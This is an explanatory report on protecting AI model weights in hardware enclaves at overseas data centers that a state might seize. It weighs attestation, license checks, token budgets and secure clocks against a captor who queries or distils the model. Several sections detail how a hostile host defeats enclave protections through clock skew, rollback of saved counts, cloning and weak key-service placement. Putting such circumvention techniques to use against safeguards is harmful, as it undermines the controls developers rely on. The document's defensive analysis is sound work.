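# Seized AI Enclaves: What an Operator Can Extract by Querying a Model It Cannot Read

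## What can an operator do with a running enclave whose weights it cannot read?

An AI developer that wants to serve customers abroad can run its model in someone else's data center. Anyone who can read the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can copy the model and run it anywhere. To prevent this, the developer runs the model inside an enclave, a hardware-protected environment whose memory the data center's owner cannot read. The enclave does not hide the model's answers, because customers pay for them.

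Suppose a state takes over the data center while the model is running, and the developer finds out and refuses to release any more keys for decrypting the weights. The model keeps running because its weights are already decrypted in protected memory, and the program around them still answers any request it receives. The captor is whoever now holds the facility, whether a state, the company that ran the site, or a third party. The captor cannot copy the model out, but it can still query the model, use the answers, and train another model on them.

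### Why the question arises now

Running models abroad lets developers answer the queries of users there with less delay, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build data centers there for frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. The first 500 megawatts of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi were due to come online before the end of 2026, according to Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). In July 2026 the US Commerce Department lifted its controls on chip exports to the UAE. Emirati companies can now host frontier models without the security conditions attached to earlier shipments, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).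 The region's data centers had already become targets in a war by the time the controls were lifted. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the UAE and Bahrain, and Iranian missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again in the summer.

US policy has since turned against building data centers abroad, at least in rhetoric. In November 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reported that Trump wanted to penalize such projects "because China will take all of them", though he did not explain how the tax would work. The same week, the Commerce Department announced a rule against remote access to advanced chips through overseas data centers (NPR, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026). That rule concerns customers who rent the chips remotely, whereas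 a captor would have physical access to them.

As of late November 2026, there is no publicly known seizure of a facility that was serving a frontier model. The attacks in the Gulf wrecked data centers, but nobody took them over. AWS said in September that it could not restore data that customers had stored only at two of the sites, according to Mint's *Why are data centres modern wartime targets?* (2026). The nearest thing to a seizure is a Russian decree of November 2026 that requires private data centers to reserve 10% of their capacity and hand it to the state within 24 hours of a demand, according to TechRadar's *Russian data centers ordered to save 10% of capacity for state use* (2026). The owners keep their facilities and receive payment, and the state gets computing capacity rather than anyone's running model. Still, a takeover need not involve soldiers. Brookings similarly notes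 that host governments may have lawful powers to compel a company to disclose data or alter its operations.

### Weights, enclaves and keys

Inference means running a trained model to get an answer. The model takes in text as tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word, and writes its answer one token at a time. Every token requires arithmetic on the model's weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs, since renamed Irregular, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Methods exist for computing on numbers while they stay encrypted, but the white paper describes them as too immature for inference at this scale. The weights therefore have to stay decrypted somewhere in the machine for as long as the model runs.

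An enclave keeps the model's weights where the rest of the machine cannot read them. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that, on the main processor (the CPU), a memory encryption engine encrypts data before they go into memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. The enclave is often a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The software underneath can start and stop this confidential virtual machine but cannot read what it holds. The hardware also disables debugging tools that would let an administrator watch the program run.

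Large models do most of their arithmetic on GPUs, which are separate chips from the CPU, so the enclave's protection has to cover them too. Some GPUs have a confidential mode for this; the white paper's example is NVIDIA's H100. In one arrangement, a program in the CPU part of the enclave decrypts the data, re-encrypts it and sends it to the GPU, which decrypts it in its own private memory. A big model usually runs across several GPUs in one server, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the security of the links between those GPUs out of their analysis.

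The host consists of the machines, system software, network and storage around the enclave. The enclave can communicate with the outside world only through the host.

Before the developer hands over the key to the weights, it needs to know what is really running in a building that it does not control. Attestation supplies the evidence. As the enclave starts, the hardware takes measurements, which are cryptographic fingerprints of the firmware, the operating system and the application code. It then signs them with a key for which the chip's manufacturer vouches. A changed program produces a different fingerprint. Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft report of the US standards institute NIST, built a prototype of this on an Intel enclave. Their prototype and the white paper's reference design release the key in much the same order:

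1. The host starts the enclave and gives it the encrypted weights, which the enclave cannot yet read.
2. The enclave creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. It obtains a signed attestation report that contains the code's measurements and the public key.
3. A key service checks the signature and compares the measurements with the values that the developer has approved.
4. If they match, the key service encrypts the key to the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it back. The host carries this message but cannot open it.
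5. The enclave opens the message, decrypts the weights into protected memory and begins to answer requests.

### Why refusing a key takes effect only at a restart

The developer can refuse an enclave only when it requests the key. After that, the enclave has everything it needs to answer: a prompt, the program and the weights. In the basic design, it sends nothing to the key service while it works. Pattern Labs and Anthropic even suggest that developers of particularly risky models keep the key service offline by default and connect it only when an enclave has to decrypt the weights, which would not work if every answer required the key service. Neither the white paper nor Bartock and colleagues spell out what this means for a seizure, but the order of the steps implies that the developer could not stop a running enclave from answering by withholding the key.

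The captor can run the model only until the machine restarts. A power failure, crash or reboot erases the decrypted weights from memory. The new enclave must go through attestation again and request the key, which the developer will now refuse. The captor still has the encrypted weights on disk and can store them in the hope that someone will one day steal the key or break the encryption, a risk that the white paper lists.

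The captor therefore has to keep the seized machines powered, cooled and free of crashes, possibly for months. It cannot ship them to a safer place without switching them off. It also cannot start the model on more machines as long as every new enclave needs a key from the developer. Each node that fails is lost for good, so the captor's supply of answers shrinks over time.

All this presupposes that the key service stands somewhere the captor cannot reach. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three places for it:

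- in the cloud of the company that hosts the model;
- on a machine of the developer's own;
- inside an enclave at the serving site.

An earlier RAND report on securing model weights has been read as effectively requiring the enclave at the serving site for the models that need the most protection, because the key then never leaves protected hardware. That is sensible advice against theft, but it could backfire in a seizure. If the key service runs on captured machines and releases the key to any enclave with the approved measurements, the captor can restart the model as often as it likes, and the developer can't prevent this by withholding the key. For a site that might be seized, it seems better to run the key service on the developer's own premises, as the seizure scenario assumes.

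A developer that controls access to its models can cut users off. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice and disabled the models for all users worldwide, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). A developer could not do this at a seized facility unless it had built a shutoff into the enclave beforehand.

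### What the captor controls

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* for confidential virtual machines with GPUs describes how far a model's owner trusts the platform operator, the company that runs the machines. The owner relies on the operator for availability, for launching the enclave correctly and for running the platform in the approved way, but does not trust it with decrypted weights, the model's keys or the enclave's memory. A companion version for clusters under Kubernetes, a common system for spreading programs across many servers, adds that the operator can delete a running workload or refuse to schedule one.

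A captor can do everything the operator could, but is not bound by the operator's contract. The developer can no longer rely on the captor to keep the enclave available, or for anything else, so only the hardware still limits what the captor can do.

| What the captor controls | What the captor does not control |
|---|---|
| Power: it can keep the machines running or switch them off | The protected memory of the CPU and the GPUs, where the decrypted weights lie |
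| The network: it decides which messages reach the enclave and which leave it | The keys that decrypt the weights |
| Scheduling: it can launch, stop or delete workloads | The measured code: an altered program fails attestation and gets no key |
| Storage, including the encrypted weights and any files that the enclave saves outside its own memory | The hardware's signing key, so it cannot forge an attestation report |
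| Incoming requests, and perhaps the credentials of customers | The developer's key service, if it stands elsewhere |

The captor may be able to get customer credentials, depending on where they are stored. In NVIDIA's scheme, the customer's company decides who may call the model, and a gateway in front of the enclave enforces that decision. If the gateway runs on ordinary machines at the seized site, the captor can read the passwords and access keys stored there, or bypass the gateway and send requests directly to the enclave.

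The right-hand column applies only if the hardware protection holds, as the seizure scenario assumes. This assumption favors the developer. Researchers have published physical attacks on enclaves, a captor has the machines and as much time as it wants, and NVIDIA expressly excludes physical attacks from what its design protects against. A captor that succeeded with such an attack could read the weights and would not need to query the model. The developer faces losses through querying even when the enclave works as designed.

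### Questions instead of theft

The captor can use the enclave as an oracle, a system that it can question without limit but cannot open. The obvious use is to have the model write software or analyze documents, as it did for paying customers, until the machines stop.

Distillation can give the captor a model that outlasts the seized machines. The captor trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of the enclave's model, the teacher. To do this, the captor sends the teacher many prompts and records the answers. A prompt might contain a faulty computer program, and the answer a corrected version with an explanation. The captor then trains the student to produce each recorded answer, token by token, when given the same prompt. With enough examples, the student also handles prompts that were not in the collection. The captor has access to the student's weights, so it can copy them and run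 them in any data center.

The student, however, is not a copy of the teacher. Someone who steals weights has the complete model at once, while distillation requires a student model to start from, computing power to train it and a great many good answers. How much of the teacher's ability the student acquires is an empirical question.

Neither of the two main documents on such systems covers an operator that queries the model. NVIDIA lists what its design protects against, such as an administrator reading the enclave's memory or an attacker copying unencrypted weights off a disk. It also lists what the design does not cover, including faulty inference code, side channels (leaks through traces such as timing) and denial of service. Queries by the operator appear on neither list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume a stronger adversary, with complete control of every machine and network outside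 the enclave, but they too focus on keeping the enclave's contents secret and its code intact. They come closest to addressing queries when they call for defenses against extracting the weights and architecture from a deployed model, but they do not discuss distillation. The omission is understandable, because an operator can send an ordinary prompt and read the reply without breaching that secrecy or altering the code.

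Encrypting the traffic does not stop the captor from querying the model either. In the white paper's more private design, a customer checks the enclave's attestation report, takes the public key from it and encrypts a prompt so that only the enclave can read it. This keeps the captor from reading customers' prompts, but anyone can encrypt a prompt with the public key, so the captor can send its own prompts the same way.

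That leaves the serving code, the program inside the enclave that accepts requests, runs the model and returns answers. The captor cannot change it without losing the weights, so if it includes a license check, the model will still answer only when that check passes. But the captor can probably read the code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the program image is normally not secret and warn developers against putting secrets in it, because others could recover them by reverse engineering. A password hidden in the serving code would therefore offer little protection. The check has to depend on something the captor does not have, such as a signature from a key the developer keeps outside the facility.

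## Which requests can license checks inside the serving code refuse?

A captor cannot just delete a license check, because an altered copy of the serving code would fail attestation and never receive the key to the weights. This protection has a gap if the key service still approves an older version of the code that lacks the check. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes the same problem for AI chips that run only with a license. An attacker could load old firmware that the manufacturer signed before the licensing mechanism existed. Chips can prevent this with a hardware counter that only goes up and sets the oldest firmware version the chip may run. A model developer can remove old measurements from the key service's list, and should do so early, because an operator that expects a takeover could start an old version beforehand and leave it running.

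### Failing open and failing closed

A license check can test only the inputs it receives, and requests, permits, saved files and usually the time of day all reach the enclave through the host. A digital signature shows that nobody has forged or altered a message, but not that the message is recent or that no other message went missing. The developer therefore has to decide in advance whether the model keeps answering when an expected input is absent (failing open) or stops (failing closed).

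A shutdown order works only if it arrives, so a captor who controls the network can keep the model running by blocking the developer's signed order. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) argues for a dead man's switch in chips because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place. The chip holds a usage allowance that starts at zero when the power comes on. A valid license raises the allowance, and each operation lowers it. The chip halts when the allowance reaches zero, so the licensor can stop it by issuing no more licenses.

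The drawback is that a broken cable has the same effect as a refusal. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that operators have time to restore contact by satellite or by carrying storage devices to the site. After a seizure, the captor could also keep using the model until the current license expired.

### Four checks and the inputs they read

| Check | What it reads | Who supplies it | When the input is missing |
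|---|---|---|---|
| Requester authentication | A signature on each request | Anyone who holds an approved signing key | That request fails, but the model stays ready for the next |
| Signed expiry date | A permit with an end date, and the current time | The developer signs the permit; the host usually supplies the time | Without a permit the model stops; without a time, it depends on how the developer wrote the code |
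| Signed reply to a random challenge | The enclave's own random number, signed and returned | The developer | The model stops when the previous permission runs out |
| Signed token budget | A permit for a number of tokens, and a running count | The developer signs the permit; the enclave counts | The model stops when it has used up the budget |

Which requests requester authentication can refuse depends on what the signature covers. If it covers only a login, a captor that obtains the login can attach any prompt to it. If it covers the whole request, the captor can only resend requests it has recorded, which yields more answers to questions somebody else chose. The enclave can refuse these too if it keeps the serial numbers of past requests in its protected memory. A restart would erase that list, but it would also erase the weights. The approved public keys must be part of the measured code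 or carry the developer's signature. Otherwise, the captor could add a key of its own. However, a captor that seizes a customer's private key can pass the check with any prompt it writes, and nothing in the check would ever make the key stop working.

A license check can refuse requests made after a permit expires, but only if the enclave has a reliable clock. The captor cannot change the date in a signed permit, and replaying an older permit doesn't help because it expires sooner. But if the enclave gets the time from the host, the captor can indefinitely report a date before the permit expires.

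With a random challenge, the developer can establish that a permission is new without relying on a clock:

1. The enclave draws a random number and hands it to the host.
2. The host forwards the number to the developer.
3. The developer signs the number, together with the amount of further use it allows.
4. The enclave checks the signature and the number, and continues.

The captor cannot reuse a recorded reply because it contains an old number. Petrie proposes 128-bit numbers for his chips and estimates the chance that a new one matches the number in any of 36 trillion earlier licenses at about one in 10^25. The number has to come from a source the captor cannot influence, so the design mixes several sources. The captor can still withhold the challenge or the reply, but then the model stops.

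Requiring the developer's signature helps only if the developer knows about the seizure. If the captor keeps the takeover secret, the developer will sign its challenges as before. The signed reply must also state how long the permission lasts, and if it gives a number of hours, the enclave needs a clock again.

A token budget limits each permit by output instead of time. The serving code produces the tokens, so it can count them without relying on the host. Each permit must work only once, which the developer can ensure by including a fresh random number from the enclave. A budget tied to that number is the strongest of the four checks against a captor, because it fails closed and needs neither a clock nor a secret at the site. If a facility has *n* enclaves and each permit allows *B* tokens, the captor gets at most *n* × *B* tokens after the developer stops signing. This assumes that each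 enclave keeps an accurate count. If an enclave saves its count on the host's disk, the captor can roll it back to an earlier value, and a captor that can run clones of an enclave gets a separate count for each.

### One seizure, two deployments

Suppose a developer serves customers in the Gulf from a local data center but routes all requests through its own gateway in another country. The gateway checks the customer's account, signs the request and forwards it to the enclave. The enclave encrypts its answer so that only the gateway can read it. When the developer learns of a seizure, it shuts the gateway down.

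The captor now has the machines and perhaps months of recorded traffic, but not the gateway's signing key, so the enclave refuses any new prompt. Even if the enclave accepted an old one, the captor could not read the answer. Requester authentication is enough here, without a permit or a clock. Before the shutdown, the captor could pose as a customer and send questions through the gateway, but the developer would see them and could close the account. Stealing the gateway's key would defeat the arrangement. Petrie discusses this risk for the keys that sign chip licenses and recommends keeping them in certified security hardware and requiring several independent parties to approve their use. Routing requests through another country also loses some of the speed that the developer went abroad to gain.

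In a second deployment, a local bank or ministry queries the enclave directly and signs requests with its own key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list a customer's own premises as one place to deploy an enclave that hides the model. If the customer's key is on a seized server, the captor can copy it. If the key is in a security module that never reveals it, the captor can use the module to sign new prompts while holding the machine. The government may also order the customer to cooperate, or the customer may be the captor. In all these cases, requester authentication lets the captor's prompts through because the enclave cannot distinguish the customer from someone else using the customer's key.

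The second deployment therefore needs a permit from the developer rather than the customer. An expiry date would work only if the enclave had a trustworthy clock. The developer could instead sign each permit in response to a fresh challenge from the enclave and limit it to a set number of tokens. If the developer declined to sign the next permit, the model would stop once it had used those tokens. Some customers will want to run without any outside connection, so the developer would have to issue their permits in advance, and a captor could use any that were left.

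A developer that runs its own gateway on ordinary machines at the seized site is in the same position as one with a local customer, because the captor gets the signing key along with the building.

### MLCapsule: an enclave on the client's own machine

*MLCapsule* (Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues, 2018) describes an enclave designed for a case very close to the second deployment, years before developers considered enclaves for large language models. A client runs a company's model, at that time an image classifier, on the client's own computer. The client's data never leave the machine, while the company keeps its weights secret and still charges per query.

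The client first downloads the enclave's program, which it may inspect, and the hardware attests that the program is running in isolation. The company then sends the encrypted weights. The enclave seals them by encrypting them with a key that only the same program on the same processor can derive, and the client stores the result on its own disk. From then on the client needs no contact with the company, which is convenient if it sometimes switches its computer off. At a facility that might be seized, however, sealing would be as dangerous as an on-site key service, because a restart would no longer require the developer's consent.

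MLCapsule includes two license checks. In the simpler one, the company sets a maximum number of queries when it installs the model. The enclave counts each classification and returns an error once the count exceeds the maximum. In the other, the client sends the company a hash of its input, a short fingerprint that reveals almost nothing about the content. The company signs the hash, and the enclave answers only the input that matches it. The client cannot reuse the signature for a different input, because finding two inputs with the same hash is infeasible.

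Hanzlik and colleagues proposed the signed hash as a way to bill for single queries, but it would also help in a seizure. The developer of a language model could approve each request from a local customer by signing its hash, without reading the request, and could stop approving requests immediately. The captor would then gain nothing from the customer's credentials, as in the gateway deployment. But the customer would have to contact the developer for every question.

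#### The formal claim

The main theoretical result concerns what Hanzlik and colleagues call ML model secrecy, which they define through a game. A challenger picks a bit *b*. If *b* = 1, the client receives the real encrypted weights and queries the real enclave. If *b* = 0, the client receives a dummy package made without the weights, and its answers come straight from the model, as they would from a company's server. The client sends its queries and then guesses which of the two it faced. The system has model secrecy if the difference

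|Pr(guess is 1 when *b* = 0) − Pr(guess is 1 when *b* = 1)|

is negligible for every client with feasible computing power. If the client can't tell the two cases apart, the enclave gives it no more information about the model than a server-side API, the interface through which a customer normally queries a model on the company's machines.

The proof rests on two assumptions, that nobody can forge an attestation report and that the encryption hides its contents even from someone who can encrypt messages of their own choosing. It turns the real system into the imitation in small steps:

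- It rules out clients that obtain the weights without running the approved program, since such a client would have forged a report.
- It replaces the enclave's answers with answers taken directly from the model, which are the same.
- It replaces the encrypted weights with an encryption of zero. A client that noticed the change would have broken the encryption.

After the last step the client holds nothing that depends on the weights except the answers.

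The theorem does not limit how much the answers themselves reveal, and Hanzlik and colleagues acknowledge that any such limit would have to rest on empirical data. Their game also puts no fixed cap on the number of queries. The theorem still holds if a captor asks a billion questions and trains a student model on the replies, because a customer with an unlimited account on an ordinary API could do the same. The company that runs such an API can watch the traffic and close the account, but the developer of a seized enclave cannot. The query counter would restore a limit, but the theorem does not cover it, and they concede that Intel's enclaves could not tell whether the saved state they loaded was the latest one.

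#### A defense that reads the queries

MLCapsule also runs another group's model-stealing detector, Prada, inside the enclave. Prada keeps a set of the client's past queries and adds a new one only if it differs enough from those already in it. The set grows steadily with ordinary use. Queries designed to copy a model tend to resemble each other, so the set stops growing, and the enclave can refuse to answer.

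Hanzlik and colleagues measured the detector's speed but relied on its inventors for how well it works. With 3,000 stored samples, it took 35 milliseconds per query for small images of handwritten digits and 2.2 seconds for larger images of traffic signs, five times as long as outside the enclave. They also trained a classifier to recognize queries that probe a model's architecture. In a test, it caught all 500 malicious images and rejected none of 500 harmless ones, though they warn that this attack was not disguised.

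A detector of this kind has an advantage over a permit because its input is the captor's own prompt, which the captor cannot withhold. But the captor can write the prompt to look like ordinary use. Hanzlik and colleagues add that a provider could identify and expel a client caught stealing, but that threat would do little to deter a captor who has already seized the building.

The prototype ran on an ordinary Intel processor without a GPU. It took 1.55 times as long as unprotected code for one image network and 2.16 times as long for another. Its designers told readers not to use that generation of Intel's enclaves in practice because a new attack had broken them.

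### Licensing a chip and licensing a model

The most detailed work on expiring licenses concerns AI chips and aims to keep smuggled or stolen ones from working. In Petrie's 2024 firmware design, a license is a small file signed by a regulator. It names one chip, carries a serial number and grants a number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. The example license allows 10^15 cycles, which would last just under six days at two billion cycles a second, close to the speed of a current data-center GPU.

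When the chip starts, it checks for a license with its own device number, a valid signature and a serial number higher than any it has used before, and refuses to compute without one. Once it finds a license, it records the serial number, adds the cycles the license grants to its meter and counts down as it works. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for the next license. Any unused cycles are lost when the power goes off.

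This design requires a small permanent memory that the chip's owner can't rewrite, and firmware that the chip verifies at startup and that nobody can roll back to an older version. Based on NVIDIA's description of its H100, Petrie thinks the chip probably has both, though it is unclear how much of the memory is free. There may be only tens or hundreds of free bits, which would limit the number of licenses the chip could use over its life. A chip without such memory could send the regulator a request with random data at each startup. The design also includes attestation that the chip has used up its old licenses, so that the owner can't hoard them, and several meters that check each other, but these features are less essential.

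With a chip license, the chip counts cycles whatever program is running, so when the license runs out, the captor can't use the GPUs to serve the frontier model or train a student model. A license check in the serving code stops only the one model, and the captor could then wipe the machines and use the GPUs for its own purposes. But the developer can add this check by itself on hardware with a confidential mode, whereas a chip license depends on the manufacturer and whoever signs the licenses. Petrie would have regulators rather than chip companies decide whether to sign. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts that manufacturers would build in licensing only under regulation or a treaty.

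*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that inspects everything going in and out. This processor could require a valid license for computations of a certain size, and could keep a model's weights encrypted so that only particular chips can use them. It would also block a chip that had not installed an update within a set interval, such as three months. Three months would be far too long for a seized facility, but the proposal allows the authorities to shorten the interval.

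### How mature the hardware is

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024) estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to secure such mechanisms adequately, and noted that existing commercial versions are generally not built to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the hardware. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) called research on licensing AI hardware "currently nascent". They pointed to one commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, which unlocks certain functions of a processor when the customer buys a license. This precedent is of limited use for a seizure because a captor, unlike Intel's customers, has no contract to lose. A captor fits the most hostile setting in O'Gara and colleagues' list, in which attackers spend heavily and do not care whether anyone notices.

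The position had changed little by April 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 mechanisms by how close they were to use. It placed on-chip metering, on-chip off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing in the category "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. After development, adoption on a sufficient scale could take another four years. The paper also describes a RAND scheme in which a chip without a valid license drops to 1% of its normal performance. Under that scheme, a seized node would still answer queries, but about 100 times more slowly.

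None of these assessments rates a license check in a language model's serving code. The closest entry in Ansari's list is a signed certificate that an authority must renew periodically. Ansari considers a version built on today's commercial enclaves "near-term", meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research. He classes a version that could resist a state with physical access to the chips as requiring R&D.

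## Can an enclave enforce a rate limit when the host controls the clock and the storage?

To hold a model to 60,000 output tokens per minute, an enclave needs an accurate token count and an accurate clock. The captor can defeat the limit by falsifying either one. If the clock runs fast, the next minute's allowance arrives early, and if the count returns to zero, the captor gets the same allowance again. If the model has an expiry date, the captor can delay it by slowing the clock.

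### Elapsed time and the date

A computer's hardware can measure how much time has passed, but it gets the date from elsewhere. According to *SoK*, a survey of clock security (Nasrullah and Anwar, 2025), a processor usually counts the cycles of a clock signal, typically from a quartz crystal, starting when the machine is switched on. System software converts the count into seconds and gets the current date from a network. Even a correctly signed time message gives the wrong time if it arrives late.

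Software Guard Extensions (SGX), Intel's older kind of enclave, protects part of a single program rather than a whole virtual machine. An enclave on the first SGX processors could not read the cycle counter, so it had to get the value from the operating system, which could return any number. Intel also offered a trusted-time service, deprecated since 2020, which could guarantee where the time came from but not that it was current. The enclave received the service's replies through software that the host controlled, so by Nasrullah and Anwar's reasoning the host could have held back a correct reply.

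A later system called T3E takes the time from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip in the same machine. The enclave can use each timestamp only a fixed number of times and then stalls until it gets a new one, so a host that delays timestamps also slows the program down. However, the right number of uses depends on the workload, and the TPM's owner, who in a seized facility would be the captor, can configure its clock to run up to 32.5% fast or slow.

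A large language model would more likely run in a confidential virtual machine, which has a better clock. Intel's TDX does not let the virtual machine change its own cycle counter. If the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, shifts the counter while the machine is paused, the hardware raises an error when the machine resumes. AMD's SecureTSC feature gives each confidential virtual machine a counter that rises steadily whatever the hypervisor does to its own counter. With either feature, the serving code can time a per-minute limit without relying on the host or the network for the time.

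These features protect the counter against hostile software. A captor also has the hardware, and Nasrullah and Anwar describe how someone with physical access can change the frequency of a quartz crystal. Their example is an industrial control unit rather than a server, so it is unclear how much a captor could alter a seized node's clock this way.

Neither TDX nor SecureTSC supplies the date. An enclave that checks an expiry date must therefore get at least one reliable reading of the current date over a network the captor may control. In principle, the developer could send the date with the key to the weights, in a signed reply to a random challenge from the enclave. The enclave would time the exchange on its protected counter, reject a slow reply, and afterwards add the elapsed time to the date it received. A captor that arrived later could not turn this clock back by withholding messages,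 because the enclave would need no further messages to keep time.

### Triad and TriHaRd

Triad, a 2023 protocol, is designed to give SGX enclaves reliable time by having several of them cooperate. Each enclave tracks time with its own cycle counter. When the operating system interrupts an enclave, the enclave can no longer rely on its time, so it requests the time from the others. If none of them can respond, it uses a remote time server. An enclave adopts another's time if that time is later than its own, so no clock goes backward.

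The original paper on Triad did not test it under attack. Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne (2025), in *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*, rebuilt the protocol from its published description, because its code was closed, and ran three nodes on one server. Even without an attack, the clocks drifted by about 110 microseconds per second, while NTP, the standard internet time protocol, tolerates 15. They attribute this to Triad calibrating its clocks over a second or less, whereas NTP takes between 16 seconds and 36 hours.

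They then had the host of one node delay some of its calibration messages by 100 milliseconds. Depending on which messages the host delayed, the node's clock lost 91 milliseconds per second or gained 113. With the slow clock, a 30-day permit would last 33 days. With the fast clock, a limit of 60,000 tokens per minute would let through about 67,000. The fast clock also made the two honest nodes' clocks jump forward whenever they requested the time from the compromised node. Triad guarantees that a timestamp comes from a genuine enclave but doesn't check whether that enclave's clock is right.

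TriHaRd adds such a check. Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2026), in *TriHaRd*, a paper that first appeared in December 2025, assume a cluster of 2*f* + 1 machines of which at most *f* are hostile. The protocol works as follows:

- Each enclave calibrates its clock against a remote time server over a long interval, for example 100 seconds.
- It asks the other enclaves only whether their clocks agree with its own, and never adjusts its clock to theirs.
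- It gives out timestamps only while its clock agrees with the time server and with *f* other enclaves.
- It repeats the check at least every 1.5 seconds, even if the operating system never interrupts it.

Without an attack, the clocks stayed within 50 microseconds of the reference on a single machine and within a millisecond across several cloud machines. In the attack tests, which used a single machine, one of three nodes had a hostile host. When the host tried to slow that node's clock, its timestamps stayed within 130 microseconds of the correct time, whereas a Triad node under a comparable attack lost 93 milliseconds every second. The attacked node was available only 60% of the time. When the host tried to speed the clock up, the node failed its checks and stopped giving out timestamps.

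In TriHaRd, Bettinger and colleagues assume an attacker who wants the service to stay available, which fits a captor who needs the model to keep answering. Their other main assumption, that most of the machines are honest, fails when a captor holds the whole site. The developer could put some of the other enclaves in another country, but the protocol is designed for enclaves that are close together, and the captor could cut off the remote ones. The serving code would then have to stop the model when it lost contact with them. TriHaRd aims to give SGX guarantees close to those of TDX and SecureTSC, so a node that already has either feature has little need of it for a per-minute limit.

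### A count that survives a restart

The host cannot change a count in protected memory, but the count disappears when the enclave stops. Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues (2017), in *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory*, note that most useful services have data that must survive a crash or a reboot. The enclave therefore encrypts the data and saves them on the host's disk. The host can't read or alter the file, but it can keep old versions and return one after a restart, which is called a rollback. Suppose an enclave saved a count of 10 million tokens yesterday and 900 million today. Both files are genuine, so if the host returns yesterday's file, the enclave cannot tell from it that a newer one exists.

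A monotonic counter is a small piece of hardware memory whose value can only rise and which keeps its value without power. An enclave uses it in this order:

1. Before it saves its data, the enclave raises the counter by one.
2. It includes the new value in the encrypted file.
3. After a restart, it loads the file and compares the value inside with the hardware counter.
4. If the value in the file is lower, the file is out of date and the enclave rejects it.

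Monotonic counters have practical drawbacks. If the machine crashes after incrementing the counter but before the file reaches the disk, an honest host looks like an attacker. Brandenburger and colleagues add that an increment typically takes several milliseconds and that the counter belongs to one machine, so the service cannot easily move to another. According to *CACTI* (Nakatsuka, Ozturk and colleagues, 2020), an SGX enclave could have at most 256 counters and increment them 100 times per day or power cycle. A model server under such a limit could not record every answer, so it would have to reserve a large block of tokens with each increment and count any left over after a crash as spent.

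Confidential virtual machines have no such counters of their own. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) notes that early SGX hardware included them, but TDX and AMD's SEV do not. The paper's own system needs a TPM, a hardware security module or a separate counter service to provide them. At a seized site, the captor would own the chips and control the connection to any outside service. A developer that ran the counter service itself would be in much the same position as one that signs permits, since the model would need its approval to continue.

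### Copies that count separately

A monotonic counter can show that a saved file is the latest one, but not that only one enclave is using it. In *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026) examined 72 proposed SGX applications and found 14 of them, about 20%, open to cloning. Eleven had no protection against rollback or cloning, and the other three used monotonic counters, which protected them only against rollback. Seven of the 14 never save their state, so they cannot be rolled back, but the host can still run several copies of them. The applications came from two public lists, and the researchers left out projects without documentation, so the 20% describes published designs rather than systems in use.

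SGX prevents the host from copying an enclave's running memory. But the host can start as many copies of the same program as the machine has room for, and neither the hardware nor the copies themselves can tell them apart. Each copy can also open data saved by any other copy on the machine, including secrets received from outside. Briongos and colleagues give the example of an attacker using rollback or cloning to get around a password manager's limit on guesses.

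*No Forking Way* (Briongos and Soriente, 2023), an earlier version of the study, explains that when an application has a working monotonic counter, copies that run one after another each continue from the latest saved state. The state splits only when several copies run at once between two updates.

None of the seven machine-learning applications in the study was vulnerable to cloning, but the study counted an application as vulnerable only if an attacker could exploit its state. The result is therefore less reassuring for a program that counts tokens than for an image classifier that keeps no state, because an attacker could split the token count across clones.

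Both papers' remedies have limits after a seizure. Briongos and Soriente's CloneBuster lets an enclave detect copies of itself on the same machine by how they compete for the processor's cache. It slowed programs by at most 4% and reached an F1 detection score of 0.999 out of 1, but it cannot detect a copy on another server. Brandenburger and colleagues instead have an application's clients keep a short record of past operations. If the host shows two clients different histories, it cannot later merge those histories without one of the clients noticing. Their protocol assumes that the clients are honest and trust each other, but after a seizure the captor may be the only client, and it has no reason to report that the count is wrong.

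### Two enclave-based rate limiters: CACTI and STAR

CACTI limits how often a person can do something on a website, such as create an account, without making them solve a CAPTCHA. Its enclave runs on the user's own computer, so a user who wants to cheat controls the host, as a captor would. The enclave produces a signed statement that the user has performed the action no more than *k* times since a given moment.

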